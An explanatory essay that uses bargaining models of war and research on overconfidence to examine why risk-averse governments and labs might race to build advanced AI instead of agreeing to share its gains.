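# Overconfidence about winning as a cause of racing among risk-averse rivals

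## Why risk-averse rivals should prefer a guaranteed share

Overconfidence about winning is one explanation of why rivals fight or race for a whole prize when they could agree to share it. Political scientists developed the idea to explain war, and economists have looked for the same error in firms that compete over new markets and technologies. The idea is now relevant to artificial intelligence, where governments and companies talk openly of a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both want democracies to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work) before authoritarian states do. Advocates of racing see the prize as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so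 large that its holder could dominate everyone else.

Racing here means competing for a decisive lead at the expense of caution or of an available agreement. This is an odd choice for a cautious actor. Most people would take half of a fortune for certain over a coin toss for all of it, and governments and company boards presumably have similar preferences when losing would be disastrous. If they race anyway, they may think their chances of winning are better than even.

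### A sure half against a gamble on the whole

Two rivals, A and B, both want a prize of size 1, which could be territory, a market or the benefits of a new technology. They can agree to divide it, so that each receives a part for certain (a guaranteed share), or they can compete, in which case the winner takes everything and the loser gets nothing. This is close to the standard set-up in the study of war. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) describes two states disputing a divisible good of size 1, with war as a winner-take-all lottery that also harms both states.

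Their two states are risk-neutral, so they value twice as much of the good exactly twice as highly. A risk-averse actor has concave utility, so it values each additional unit less than the one before. For example, an actor whose utility is the square root of its share gets a utility of 0 from nothing, about 0.71 from half the prize, and 1 from all of it, so the second half adds only about 0.29.

Let p be the chance of winning that this actor gives itself. The contest is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and a guaranteed half of the prize is worth √0.5, or about 0.707. So the actor prefers an even split unless it thinks its chance of winning is above about 71%. A risk-neutral actor, for whom half the prize is worth 0.5, prefers the contest once it thinks its chance is above 50%.

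The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that an actor values exactly as much as the gamble. With square-root utility, a chance p of winning the whole prize has a certainty equivalent of p², because √(p²) = p. An even contest therefore has a certainty equivalent of 0.25, so the actor would prefer any guaranteed share above a quarter of the prize to competing, whereas a risk-neutral actor would want at least half.

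Two risk-averse rivals have plenty of room for a deal. The settlement range is the set of divisions that both prefer to competing, given what each believes. If they agree that A's chance of winning is p, A needs a share of at least p² and B needs at least (1 − p)². In an even contest, any division that gives A between 0.25 and 0.75 suits both. If A is stronger and wins four times in five, the range for A's share is 0.64 to 0.96. The 71% figure is thus a threshold only for refusing an even split, and a rival who is rightly confident should end up with a bigger share rather than in a contest. The range narrows as the outcome becomes more predictable (its width is 2p(1 − p)), because each side has less risk to avoid.

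### Fearon's puzzle and the cost of competing

The argument so far leaves out the losses from the contest itself. The political scientist James Fearon started from those losses in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and money, so whatever division of territory or influence a war ends in, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that division beforehand. Yet wars recur. Fearon therefore argues that we can't explain a war by saying that each side expected to gain more than it lost. We have to explain what stopped them from finding a bargain that both would have preferred.

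Fearon's proof that such a bargain exists is short. If A wins a war with probability p, and the war costs A and B the amounts c(A) and c(B), measured as shares of the value of what they are fighting over, then fighting is worth p − c(A) to A and 1 − p − c(B) to B. These add up to less than 1, so for risk-neutral states any settlement that gives A between p − c(A) and p + c(B) is better than war for both. In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off. Risk aversion widens the range, and Fearon notes that it creates one even when fighting costs nothing.

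The threshold in the running example also rises if the contest destroys part of the prize. Suppose it destroys a fifth, so that the winner collects 0.8. With square-root utility, the contest's expected utility is now 0.894 × p, which beats a sure half only when p is above 79%. The risk-neutral actor's threshold is 62.5%. Greater destruction raises both thresholds and narrows the gap between them.

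| Part of the prize destroyed by the contest | Risk-neutral actor competes above | Actor with square-root utility competes above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 71% |
| One fifth | 62.5% | 79% |
| Two fifths | 83% | 91% |
| Half or more | Never | Never |

Risk aversion raises the confidence an actor needs before it will race, but an actor close enough to certain of victory will still race, because the whole prize is always worth more to it than half. A more sharply curved utility function only raises the threshold, to 84% if the fourth root replaces the square root. The exception is an actor for whom ending up with nothing is infinitely bad, since it would accept no risk of that outcome. Destruction can also make racing the worse choice at any level of confidence, as the last row of the table shows, but the actor has to estimate the destruction in advance and can get that wrong too.

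### Drexler's case for sharing abundance

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) applied this kind of reasoning to AI. The title plays on "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. Drexler expects AI to automate production and research, including AI research, and so expand what the world can produce on a scale no planner has had to consider before. He asks how this would change the incentive to grab resources.

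Drexler compares growth of 50% with growth by a factor of a thousand. If two parties each start with half of the world's resources and one takes 90% after 50% growth, the other ends up much poorer than before. After thousandfold growth, the party left with 10% still has 200 times what it started with. Drexler measures utility by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same, and going from a reasonable share to everything adds little. Trying to take everything also provokes resistance. He says "greed brings risk" and argues that the attempt has negative value once an actor accounts for that risk.

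A risk-averse actor may still prefer a contest to an even split if it is confident enough of winning. Suppose that the loser keeps what it has today and the winner takes all the growth. With logarithmic utility and 50% growth, an actor prefers the contest once it puts its chances of winning above about 58%. With thousandfold growth, the threshold rises to 91%. This large shift in favour of sharing supports Drexler's intuition, though an actor who is 95% sure of winning would still race.

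The result depends a good deal on assuming logarithmic utility. For an actor with square-root utility, the same change in the size of the prize moves the threshold from 54% to 70%, and further growth never takes it past 71%, because enlarging an already large prize barely changes how much half of it is worth relative to the whole. The argument that "there will be enough for everyone" is therefore weaker than it sounds unless the value of further gains falls off steeply. Drexler can reply that it does. His later essay of the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, observes that people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, even though the two steps add the same logarithmic utility.

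The essay also concedes that the value people place on status limits the argument, and that the value they place on power over others "remains problematic". It makes the whole case depend on decision-makers understanding in advance how large the gains could be. That condition concerns beliefs about the size of the prize. Drexler's talk has little more than a passing remark about who would win it: "If you fight over stuff, you probably lose." A leader who thinks he will probably win has no reason to accept that claim.

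### What the argument needs

The argument for shares requires concave utility, a divisible prize, an enforceable deal and accurate beliefs. Each of these premises can fail separately.

Fearon considered concave utility a mild assumption for heads of state, who normally want to keep their territory and their office. He compared a leader who likes risk to a compulsive gambler and could name only Hitler as a possible example. The assumption is less safe when the prize is supremacy, because the second half of the prize may be worth more than the first if being ahead is what matters. An actor whose utility is the square of its share gets a utility of only 0.25 from an even split, so it will compete whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above 25%, even if it isn't overconfident.

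The assumption that rivals can divide the prize is more plausible than it looks, because in most disputes they can trade one issue against another, pay each other compensation or take turns. Fearon mentions Mafia families that avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Robert Powell (2006) went further and argued that when a prize seems indivisible, the actual problem is that the parties cannot commit to a deal.

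A decisive strategic advantage in AI seems hard to share, since two rivals cannot both dominate each other. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first to build AGI would get one. A rival only slightly behind might not be at its mercy, and rivals can also steal models or sabotage projects. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for this by letting the winner's advantage be anything from nothing to the full prize, with the loser keeping the rest. Risk aversion restrains an actor most when the loser would get nothing. If the winner instead takes 90% and the loser 10%, an actor has less to gain from winning but also less to fear from losing, and the chance of winning needed to justify racing in the running example falls from 71% to 62%.

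The most serious objection unrelated to overconfidence is that the deal must be enforceable. If neither side can trust the other to keep to a division, neither has a guaranteed share. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the danger of a catastrophe. No lab in the model overrates its chances, but they still race, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months. Under a common rule binding all three, this would take 69 months. The 18 months come from a published scenario, and Gan fits the strength of the contest to an assumed racing speed, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. But the mechanism shows that accurate beliefs alone would not produce a settlement.

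The remaining premise, and the one examined here, is that the rivals' beliefs are accurate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, argues that an AI actor who believes that it will be the winner "might rationally prefer the racing outcome", while actors who do not know who will win all do better with coordinated restraint. Whether restraint is the better choice therefore depends on which description fits the people making the decision, and on whether those who expect to win are right.

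Suppose an actor with square-root utility believes it has an 80% chance of winning a contest that is actually even. It turns down an offer of half the prize, because the offer has a utility of 0.707 and it expects 0.8 from competing. It would hold out for 64% of the prize. The actor is still risk-averse and reasons correctly from its mistaken belief. With the correct probability, it would expect a utility of only 0.5 from competing, which is equivalent to a guaranteed 25% of the prize, so it would accept the offer of twice that share.

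Risk aversion protects less against overconfidence than one might expect. When a risk-neutral actor's estimate of its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, its minimum acceptable share rises by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.80. For an actor with square-root utility, the minimum rises by 0.39, from 0.25 to 0.64, because its certainty equivalent is the square of its estimate, and above 50% the square rises faster than the estimate. Its rival may still concede that much if the rival's own estimate is modest. If both sides overestimate their chances, so that the two estimates add up to more than one (mutual optimism), the settlement range shrinks and can disappear.

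## What counts as overconfidence

An actor that believes it has an 80% chance of winning an even contest is mistaken. It may have misjudged its own abilities, its rival's abilities or how much it knows about either. But an actor may refuse half the prize without being mistaken about its chances.

### Three errors under one name

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation means overrating one's own performance or chance of success, like a student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement means believing that one ranks higher than one does, like a student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her. Overprecision means being more certain of one's beliefs than their accuracy warrants. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains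 the answer to a question, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the right answer less than half the time.

Overplacement bears most directly on a race, because winning is a comparison. Overestimation may have no effect at all. A lab that expects to finish a system in two years when it will need four has overestimated its performance, but if it makes the same mistake about its rival, its estimate of who will finish first stays where it was. It moves towards the 71% threshold only if it is more generous to itself than to the rival. (Moore and Healy also count an inflated chance of success as overestimation, and in that sense the actor who believes in 80% is guilty of it by definition.)

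Overprecision makes an actor more certain of whichever outcome it already thinks is more likely. Suppose that each of two labs thinks it is four months ahead, and that a realistic margin of error (one standard deviation of a normal distribution) is twelve months. Each then gives itself a 63% chance of winning and, with square-root utility, would settle for 40% of the prize, so they can reach a deal. Now suppose both believe that the margin of error is only six months. Their best guesses about the lead haven't changed, but each now sees a 75% chance of winning and wants at least 56% of the prize, so no division satisfies both. If they had agreed on which of them was ahead, overprecision would not have prevented a deal, because the lab that thought it was four months behind would have lowered its estimate of its own chances from 37% to 25% and accepted a smaller share.

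### How general positive illusions are

Taylor and Brown (1988) argued in *Illusion and Well-Being*, a paper on mental health, that normal people have overly positive views of themselves, an exaggerated sense of control, and unrealistic optimism about the future. Psychologists call these biases positive illusions. The inflated self-image often takes the form of overplacement, and the optimism about the future resembles overestimation. The exaggerated sense of control matters more for whether a winner could manage what it had built than for who wins.

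Taylor and Brown also claimed that the illusions help people to be happy and to care about others, and much of the later dispute concerned that claim. When the psychologists Colvin and Block challenged their evidence, Taylor and Brown (1994) replied in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* that the disputed passage documented only how common the illusions were in normal populations, not whether they were beneficial. Only the prevalence of the illusions matters for the study of racing.

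The usual evidence for overconfidence comes from surveys. Makridakis and Moleskis (2015), in *The costs and benefits of positive illusions*, cite surveys in which 94% of American professors rated themselves better than their colleagues and only 1% of Australian workers rated their job performance as below average. But they also note that these illusions tend to disappear, or take a different form, in East Asian populations. A psychologist writing in Scientific American reports that Japanese university students, asked what proportion of their peers were better than them at various things, answered around 50% on average.

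Students' self-ratings are weak evidence of how governments in Washington or Beijing estimate their chances. How much overconfidence it takes to rule out a settlement also depends on whether one rival or both are overconfident. If a contest is even and only one side is overconfident, the other will accept anything above a quarter of the prize, so a settlement remains possible unless the overconfident side puts its chances above about 87%. If both sides overestimate their chances equally, the threshold falls to 71%.

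### Easy tasks and hard ones

Moore and Healy's findings complicate the claim that people generally overrate themselves. On easy tasks, people tend to overplace themselves relative to others but underestimate their own scores. On hard tasks, they tend to underplace themselves but overestimate their scores.

To measure these errors together, Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question trivia quizzes each, some easy, some medium and some hard. After each quiz, and before seeing the answers, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They were paid for accurate estimates. Moore and Healy measured overplacement as the advantage a student believed she had over the other person, minus her actual advantage.

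| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

Their explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. In their model, a score is S + L, where S is how easy the quiz is for everybody and L is the individual's skill or luck. Someone who expected to get m and learns that she got x should guess that others got βm + (1 − β)x, where β is the variance of L divided by the combined variance of S and L. If S and L have equal variance, β is one half. A student who expected 5 and got 9 should then guess that others got 7, because she cannot tell how much of her success came from the quiz being easy. If everyone got 9, she has overplaced herself by two points. A student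 who expected 5 and got 1 on a hard quiz would guess that others got 3, and would underplace herself if they also got 1.

The underplacement can be extreme. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which students gave themselves an average 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Two rivals with such beliefs would easily reach a settlement.

Overprecision did not depend on difficulty. The students' ranges of likely scores should have contained the true score about 90% of the time. They contained it 73% of the time, and only 55% of the time when the students made the estimate before seeing the quiz. Rivals judging a race that has barely begun are in a similar position to the students who had not yet seen the quiz.

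In Moore and Healy's model, how people misjudge their own performance and their rivals' depends on whether a task turns out easier or harder than they expected. The apparent difficulty of building frontier AI (the most capable systems anyone can make at a given time) therefore doesn't by itself imply that developers will be too optimistic about how soon they will succeed and too pessimistic about beating their rivals. A lab whose models improve faster than it planned will credit some of the progress to its own talent and underestimate how much the same favourable conditions have helped everybody else. A lab that gets stuck will tend to assume that its rivals are less stuck. This suggests overplacement where labs are scaling up methods that work better than expected, and underplacement on problems that nobody has solved.

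This is an extrapolation from quizzes and market games. *Overconfidence*, by Collins, describes one such game, in which too few players entered a market when it looked difficult. AI labs also see their rivals' products and test results, which should reduce the error. In Moore and Healy's study, students who had more precise estimates of the other person's score made smaller errors when comparing themselves with that person. But the model leaves out motivation. Moore and Healy accept that people sometimes believe what they would like to be true, and an executive raising money for a race has strong reasons to want to believe his company can win it.

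### Why most people can rate themselves above average

A more basic objection is that the surveys may not show any error. Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that a majority of people can rate themselves better than average even if everyone reasons perfectly from the evidence they have.

In their example, a third of drivers are bad and have an 80% chance of causing an accident in a given period, a third are average and have a 40% chance, and a third are good and never cause one. At first nobody knows which group he belongs to. After one period, 60% of drivers have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, each of them should think he has a 5/9 chance of being good, a 1/3 chance of being average and a 1/9 chance of being bad. So 60% of drivers correctly conclude that they are probably better than average.

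People can all be right about their chances of winning a place only if those chances add up to no more than the number of places. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, give the example of ten people taking a maths test. If seven of them each see at least an even chance of finishing in the top three, their chances add up to at least 3.5, so at least one of them must be wrong. If only six think so, they may all be right, since those six may have maths degrees and the other four may not.

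In a well-known survey of drivers, 82.5% of American participants put themselves in the top 30%. That share exceeds this limit if each of them meant "I have at least an even chance of being there", but nobody asked them how sure they were.

In their 2009 paper, Benoît and colleagues offered 129 people a choice between a 50% chance of $10 and a payment of $10 if their score on an easy quiz put them in the top half. Of these, 74% bet on their score, which is within the limit for rational participants even though it is more than half. When the bet was on finishing in the top 30%, 52% chose it, and up to 60% could rationally have done so. Benoît and colleagues therefore could not reject the hypothesis that the participants were rational.

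A later version of the paper, by Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), compared the bets with the scores and reached a different conclusion. At least half of those who bet on reaching the top 30% should have got there, but only 33% did. In a second experiment, 74 students stated their chance of finishing in the top half. The average should have been about 50%, but it was 67%. Thirty-two students (43%) put their chance at 72% or more, so if the quiz had been a race for a divisible prize and they had square-root utility, they would have turned down an even split. Of those who put it at 80% or more, only 58% finished in the top half.

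That is better evidence of overplacement than any survey, though it comes from an easy quiz, where the hard-easy pattern predicts overplacement anyway. In the published version, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) conclude only that the results could not have come from rational people "who care only about money". Some participants may have enjoyed betting on themselves, and in the second experiment, overstating their chances by 30 percentage points cost them less than 54 cents on average.

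Forecasts that people make repeatedly about their own work avoid some of these problems. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites Hoffman and Burks's study of truck drivers, who persistently overestimated how many miles they would drive each week. Even a persistent error need not come from bad reasoning. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) shows that someone who learns rationally will still end up overconfident on average if he tries harder when confident and believes that trying harder exposes him more to chance. His estimates are still too high, and an actor with similar estimates may still reject a good deal.

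### Other reasons to refuse half the prize

An actor might also turn down an even split because it likes risk. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* makes this point about young people, whose riskier choices may show only that they are more tolerant of risk. Benoît and colleagues' first experiment avoids this problem. Both the bet on the quiz and the draw from a bag of poker chips paid $10 or nothing, so a participant's attitude to risk could not affect the choice. Someone who cared only about the money should have considered only the two probabilities.

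A large private payoff from winning is harder to rule out, because it makes the contest more attractive. An actor with square-root utility who correctly judges its chances to be even would normally accept half the prize. But if victory also brings the leader fame or secures their hold on office, and this adds more than 0.41 to the utility of winning, the leader will prefer the contest. The leader's gain may not benefit the country or the shareholders, who would have been better off with the split.

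Bluffing is different again, because the actor doesn't believe the number it gives. A state that privately expects a 50% chance of winning may claim 80% to get a better offer. Benoît and colleagues checked for something similar by giving a surprise second choice to the 15 students who had put their chances of finishing in the top half at 86% or more. The students could either lose $1 if they missed the top half or accept a 20% chance of losing $1. Thirteen bet on themselves again, which suggests that most had meant what they said.

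Finally, two rivals can disagree honestly because they have seen different evidence. Suppose each lab has an even chance of having made a secret breakthrough, a lab with a breakthrough beats one without, and the contest is otherwise even. A lab that has made a breakthrough should put its chances at 75%, since it is sure to beat half of its possible rivals and has an even chance against the rest. A quarter of the time, both labs have made one. Their estimates then add up to 150%, and both are above the 71% threshold, although neither lab has made an error. Over many contests, labs that say 75% would win 75% of the time. An outsider could distinguish this from overconfidence by comparing labs' estimates with how often they win, or by showing each lab the other's evidence and seeing whether their estimates converged.

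### Three cases

If a leader says he has an 80% chance of winning a war and then loses, the defeat is weak evidence that he overestimated his chances. Leaders who are right to say 80% still lose one time in five, and a defeat is two and a half times as likely if the true chance was 50% as if it was 80%. Collins remarks that stories about overconfidence leading to someone's fall rarely assess it beforehand. A historian who studies only defeats will also find many confident losers. A series of forecasts would be stronger evidence, because a leader who was right to say 80% each time would win five or fewer of ten contests only about 3% of the time. Few leaders fight ten wars, so in practice a researcher has to pool the forecasts of many leaders, or compare one leader's estimate with those of neutral experts who had the same intelligence at the time.

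A company might pay $20 million for a start-up that it believes has a 5% chance of being worth $1 billion. It will probably lose the money, but the average return is $50 million, so a company that can afford many such bets isn't being overconfident. Evidence of overconfidence would be that the probability the company wrote down when it bought the start-up is higher than the rate at which similar purchases succeed. If they succeed 1% of the time, the average return is only $10 million, and the company overestimated its chances even though it knew it was buying a long shot. If the 5% figure is right but the purchase is still bad for shareholders, perhaps because the price was $60 million, a more likely explanation is that an executive keeps much of the gain and bears little of the loss.

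A government may boast in public while doubting in private, so its internal estimates, its preparations for losing and the terms it would accept in secret are better evidence of what it believes than its public claims. In the running example, a government that privately sees an even chance of winning would accept 60% of the prize if it were sure that no better offer was coming. One that really believed its chance was 80% would refuse, because it would need 64%. An early refusal is weaker evidence of confidence, since a government that was bluffing would also hold out for a while. Internal estimates can be insincere too, because a defence ministry that wants a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate the rival's strength.

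## How disagreement over relative strength blocks a settlement

The terms each government would secretly accept depend on what it expects from fighting. The historian Geoffrey Blainey based a general explanation of war on the gap between rivals' expectations. In *The Causes of War*, as Slantchev and Tarar quote him, he argued that crises usually end in war because the two sides have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". A state that can always fight won't accept less than it expects to gain by fighting. If both states expect to gain a lot, their minimum demands may add up to more than there is to share.

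The economist Donald Wittman used the same idea in 1979 to explain why wars continue until the two sides' expectations converge. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, quote his explanation that the two sides disagree because they rely on different sources of information. They also point out that the argument doesn't require both sides to think they will probably win. If one state gives itself an 80% chance of winning and its rival gives itself 40%, the estimates add up to 120%, so at least one is too high.

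### How much disagreement a deal can survive

Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at a, and B puts its own chance at b. If both are risk-neutral and fighting would cost them c(A) and c(B), measured as shares of the prize, A needs at least a − c(A) and B needs at least b − c(B). A division can satisfy both only if

a + b ≤ 1 + c(A) + c(B).

The rivals can settle only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1 plus the combined costs of fighting, measured as shares of the prize. If fighting would cost each side a tenth of the prize, they can just about settle when each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, but not when each believes it has a 61% chance.

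With square-root utility and no costs, the minimum shares are the certainty equivalents a² and b², and the condition becomes

a² + b² ≤ 1.

Two rivals who each believe they have a 70% chance of winning each need 49% of the prize to settle, which leaves 2% to spare. The table lists various estimates A might have of its own chances and, for each, the highest estimate B can have of its own that still allows a deal.

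| A's estimate of its own chance | Limit for B: risk-neutral, no costs | Limit for B: risk-neutral, costs of a tenth each | Limit for B: square-root utility, no costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 87% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 30% | 44% |
| 95% | 5% | 25% | 31% |

Risk aversion leaves more room for disagreement than these costs do, but the room shrinks as A becomes surer of winning. If A puts its chance of winning at 70%, the two sides' estimates can add up to 141% before a deal becomes impossible. If A puts its chance at 95%, they can add up to only 126%. Even then, a weak B whose real chance is 5% would have to believe its chance was above 31% to rule out every deal.

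If fighting also lowers each side's utility by 0.1, two rivals with square-root utility can each believe they have an 80% chance of winning and still settle. If the contest is really even, each is overrating its chances by 30 percentage points. But rivals can fail to reach a deal even when one exists.

### Gambling on a low offer

In Slantchev and Tarar's account, mutual optimism explains why neither side wants to offer generous terms, but not how their bargaining then ends in war. To explain that, they use a model in which A makes a single offer to B, who is unhappy with the existing division and can accept the offer or fight. B knows whether it is strong or weak, but A does not.

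Suppose that a strong B would win 70% of the time and a weak B 40% of the time, and that each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. If both sides are risk-neutral, a strong B accepts any offer of at least 60% of the prize, and a weak B accepts at least 30%. A can offer 60% and be sure of peace, but if B is weak, A has given away 30% of the prize more than it needed to. Or A can offer 30%, which a strong B will reject.

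If B is weak, the low offer gets A 0.3 more than the generous offer would. If B is strong, A loses 0.2, because it fights a war worth 0.2 to it when it could have kept 0.4. So if q is the chance that B is strong, the low offer is at least as good for A when 0.3 × (1 − q) is at least 0.2 × q, or when q is 60% or less. Slantchev and Tarar's general formula for this threshold is the difference between the strong and weak rivals' chances of winning, divided by the sum of that difference and the combined costs of war.

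Square-root utility makes A much more careful. If both sides have it, and the costs of war count in utility, the figures become:

| | Both risk-neutral | Both with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Share that a strong B will accept | 60% | 36% |
| Share that a weak B will accept | 30% | 9% |
| A's utility from the generous offer | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| A's utility if a weak B accepts the low offer | 0.70 | 0.95 |
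| A's utility if a strong B rejects it and fights | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A makes the low offer if the chance of a strong B is at most | 60% | 20% |

Because B is also risk-averse, it will settle for much less, so A keeps most of the prize even when it makes the generous offer. The low offer could gain A only another 0.15 and could lose it 0.60. When the chance that B is strong is between 20% and 60%, a risk-averse state makes the generous offer, while a risk-neutral one would risk the low offer.

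Overconfidence removes this protection. Suppose B is equally likely to be strong or weak, but A believes there is only a 15% chance that B is strong. With square-root utility, A expects a utility of 0.84 from the low offer and 0.80 from the generous one, so it makes the low offer. Half the time, B is strong and they fight. A's true expected utility from the low offer is 0.58, equivalent to a guaranteed third of the prize, when it could have kept 64% for certain. A risk-neutral A would have made the low offer even with accurate beliefs, so in this case overconfidence changes only the risk-averse state's choice.

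A's mistake about its own chances is not large. With accurate beliefs, it would give itself a 45% chance of winning a war against B. It gives itself about 55%, and anything above 54% is enough to make it gamble. That threshold is well below the 81% A would need to turn down an even split when war reduces its utility by 0.1. The threshold is lower because A is choosing how much to demand, expecting B to give way, rather than choosing between peace and war.

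A could also be right about how likely B is to be strong but wrong about how well B fights. Suppose A thinks a strong B would win 50% of the time and a weak B 20%, when the true figures are still 70% and 40%. A calculates that even a strong B would accept 16% of the prize. If A thinks the two kinds are equally likely, it offers 16% and is certain that this will prevent a war. But a strong B needs 36% and turns the offer down, so A has taken a risk it never intended to take.

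B may instead be the overconfident one. If a strong B believes it would win 90% of the time, it needs 64% of the prize. A would concede up to 96% to avoid a war with a strong B, so both would prefer many divisions to fighting. But if A doesn't know that B is overconfident, it will offer no more than 36%, and they will fight.

Slantchev and Tarar also describe how optimistic states can end up at war while trying to change each other's minds. A state that thinks its rival is overconfident may take steps that risk war to prove that it means what it says, and two very optimistic states may both commit themselves this way before either gives in. An optimistic state may also prepare too little and then lack the forces to make a strong rival back down.

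### Can two rational rivals both expect to win?

In the offer model, B's private information leads to war. Fey and Ramsay argue that such information could not keep two fully rational rivals optimistic up to the moment they fight.

The argument begins with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then announce simultaneously whether they want to bet. If both agree, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each player pays a fee of less than 1/6. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

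Looking only at her own die, Alice would bet on a 4, 5 or 6. With a 4, she beats three of the numbers Bob might have and loses to two. But the bet goes ahead only if Bob agrees, and even if Bob also looks only at his own die, he agrees only with a 4 or higher. Alice's 4 can then at best tie, so she should decline. Bob can work this out too, so he also declines with a 4. That leaves only 5s and 6s, and a 5 can at best tie, so both players decline with a 5 as well. Two players with 6s would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so nobody bets, whatever they roll.

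A high roll is like a good private report on the state of one's army. It justifies optimism until the other side agrees to fight, which suggests that the other side has had a good report too. The same reasoning applies to the two labs with secret breakthroughs that each put their chances at 75%. A lab without a breakthrough would have accepted half the prize, so if a lab refuses half, its rival can infer that it has made a breakthrough. Both labs should then lower their estimates to 50%, and either would gladly accept an even split.

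Fey and Ramsay turn this reasoning into a theorem. It applies when war happens only if both countries choose to stand firm, and either can have a negotiated settlement instead. The countries may have any private information about their strength, the costs of war or the likely settlement, but they share a common prior, meaning they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Both also know when war is about to begin. Under these conditions, there is no equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither country would gain by changing its own) in which they fight.

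The proof starts from all the circumstances in which the two countries go to war. In each of them, the first country, given what it knows, must expect at least as much from war as from the settlement. So on average across these circumstances, its chance of winning must be at least its share of the settlement plus its costs of fighting. The same must be true of the second country. But the two countries' chances of winning add up to 1, as do their shares of the settlement. Adding the two conditions therefore gives 1 ≥ 1 + the combined costs of war, which is impossible.

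The result is even stronger for risk-averse countries. With square-root utility, each half of an even settlement is worth 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while the two chances of winning still add up to 1.

### The dispute over the theorem

Slantchev and Tarar accept Fey and Ramsay's mathematics, but their main objection is that the setting lets one side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning a war and would suffer losses worth 25% of the prize, so that fighting is worth 25% of the prize to each. The only settlement available gives A 80% and B 20%, so B prefers war, and both sides know all the facts. Yet in Fey and Ramsay's setting A can choose to negotiate, and B has to accept its 20%. War is avoided because A can impose the settlement, whatever either side believes.

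Economists had already proved a similar theorem about trade. Two rational traders with a common prior cannot both knowingly expect to gain from betting against each other on a risky asset. Slantchev and Tarar argue that the comparison with war fails, because a trader who doesn't like a deal can decline it and keep what she has, whereas a state that wants to avoid war has to offer its opponent something at least as good as fighting. A trader with good private information also wants to hide it, while a strong state wants its strength known so that it gets better terms, and a weak state wants to look strong. A threat to fight may therefore be a bluff, so the opponent learns less from it than a trader learns from another trader's agreement to bet.

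Fey and Ramsay had also criticized models like the single-offer one. Once a strong B has turned down the low offer, A knows that B is strong and would like to offer more. War happens only because the model's rules don't allow a second offer. If the two sides had a hotline, one of them would always call with a proposal that the other would accept.

Slantchev and Tarar answer that A may remain optimistic after a refusal if B could be more than two kinds of rival. In a version of their numerical example, B is equally likely to be weak, moderate or very strong, with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. A risk-neutral A first offers 15% of the prize, which only a weak B accepts. If B refuses, A knows that B is equally likely to be moderate or very strong. Given another chance, A would offer 40%, which is enough for a moderate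 B but not for a very strong one, which needs 65%. They also model the hotline by letting A reopen talks whenever B decides to fight. B then cannot start a war without A's consent, so peace holds and A never concedes anything.

In their first reply, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) called the setting of their theorem a "thought experiment". They had chosen it as a case in which mutual optimism ought to produce war if it ever does, not as a realistic picture of a crisis. They then turned to models in which either side can start a war, and concluded that optimism on one side is what matters. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light is on when both are in, but one student is enough to switch it on.

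In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) criticize Slantchev and Tarar's claim that war occurs in the offer model if and only if both sides are optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when it thinks a strong B is unlikely enough to justify the low offer. Fey and Ramsay object that this makes the claim true almost by definition, since the low offer is what leads to war. They also point out that the risk of war falls as A becomes more optimistic. In the risk-neutral example, war happens 60% of the time if A puts the chance of a strong B at 60%, but only 10% of the time if A puts it at 10%.

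That second objection holds only if A's beliefs are accurate. If B is actually strong half the time, a risk-neutral A makes the low offer whenever it puts the chance that B is strong below 60%, and the risk of war is 50% however low A's estimate is. In Fey and Ramsay's calculation, the risk of war falls as A becomes more optimistic because strong rivals really are rarer when A thinks they are, which isn't the case when A is overconfident.

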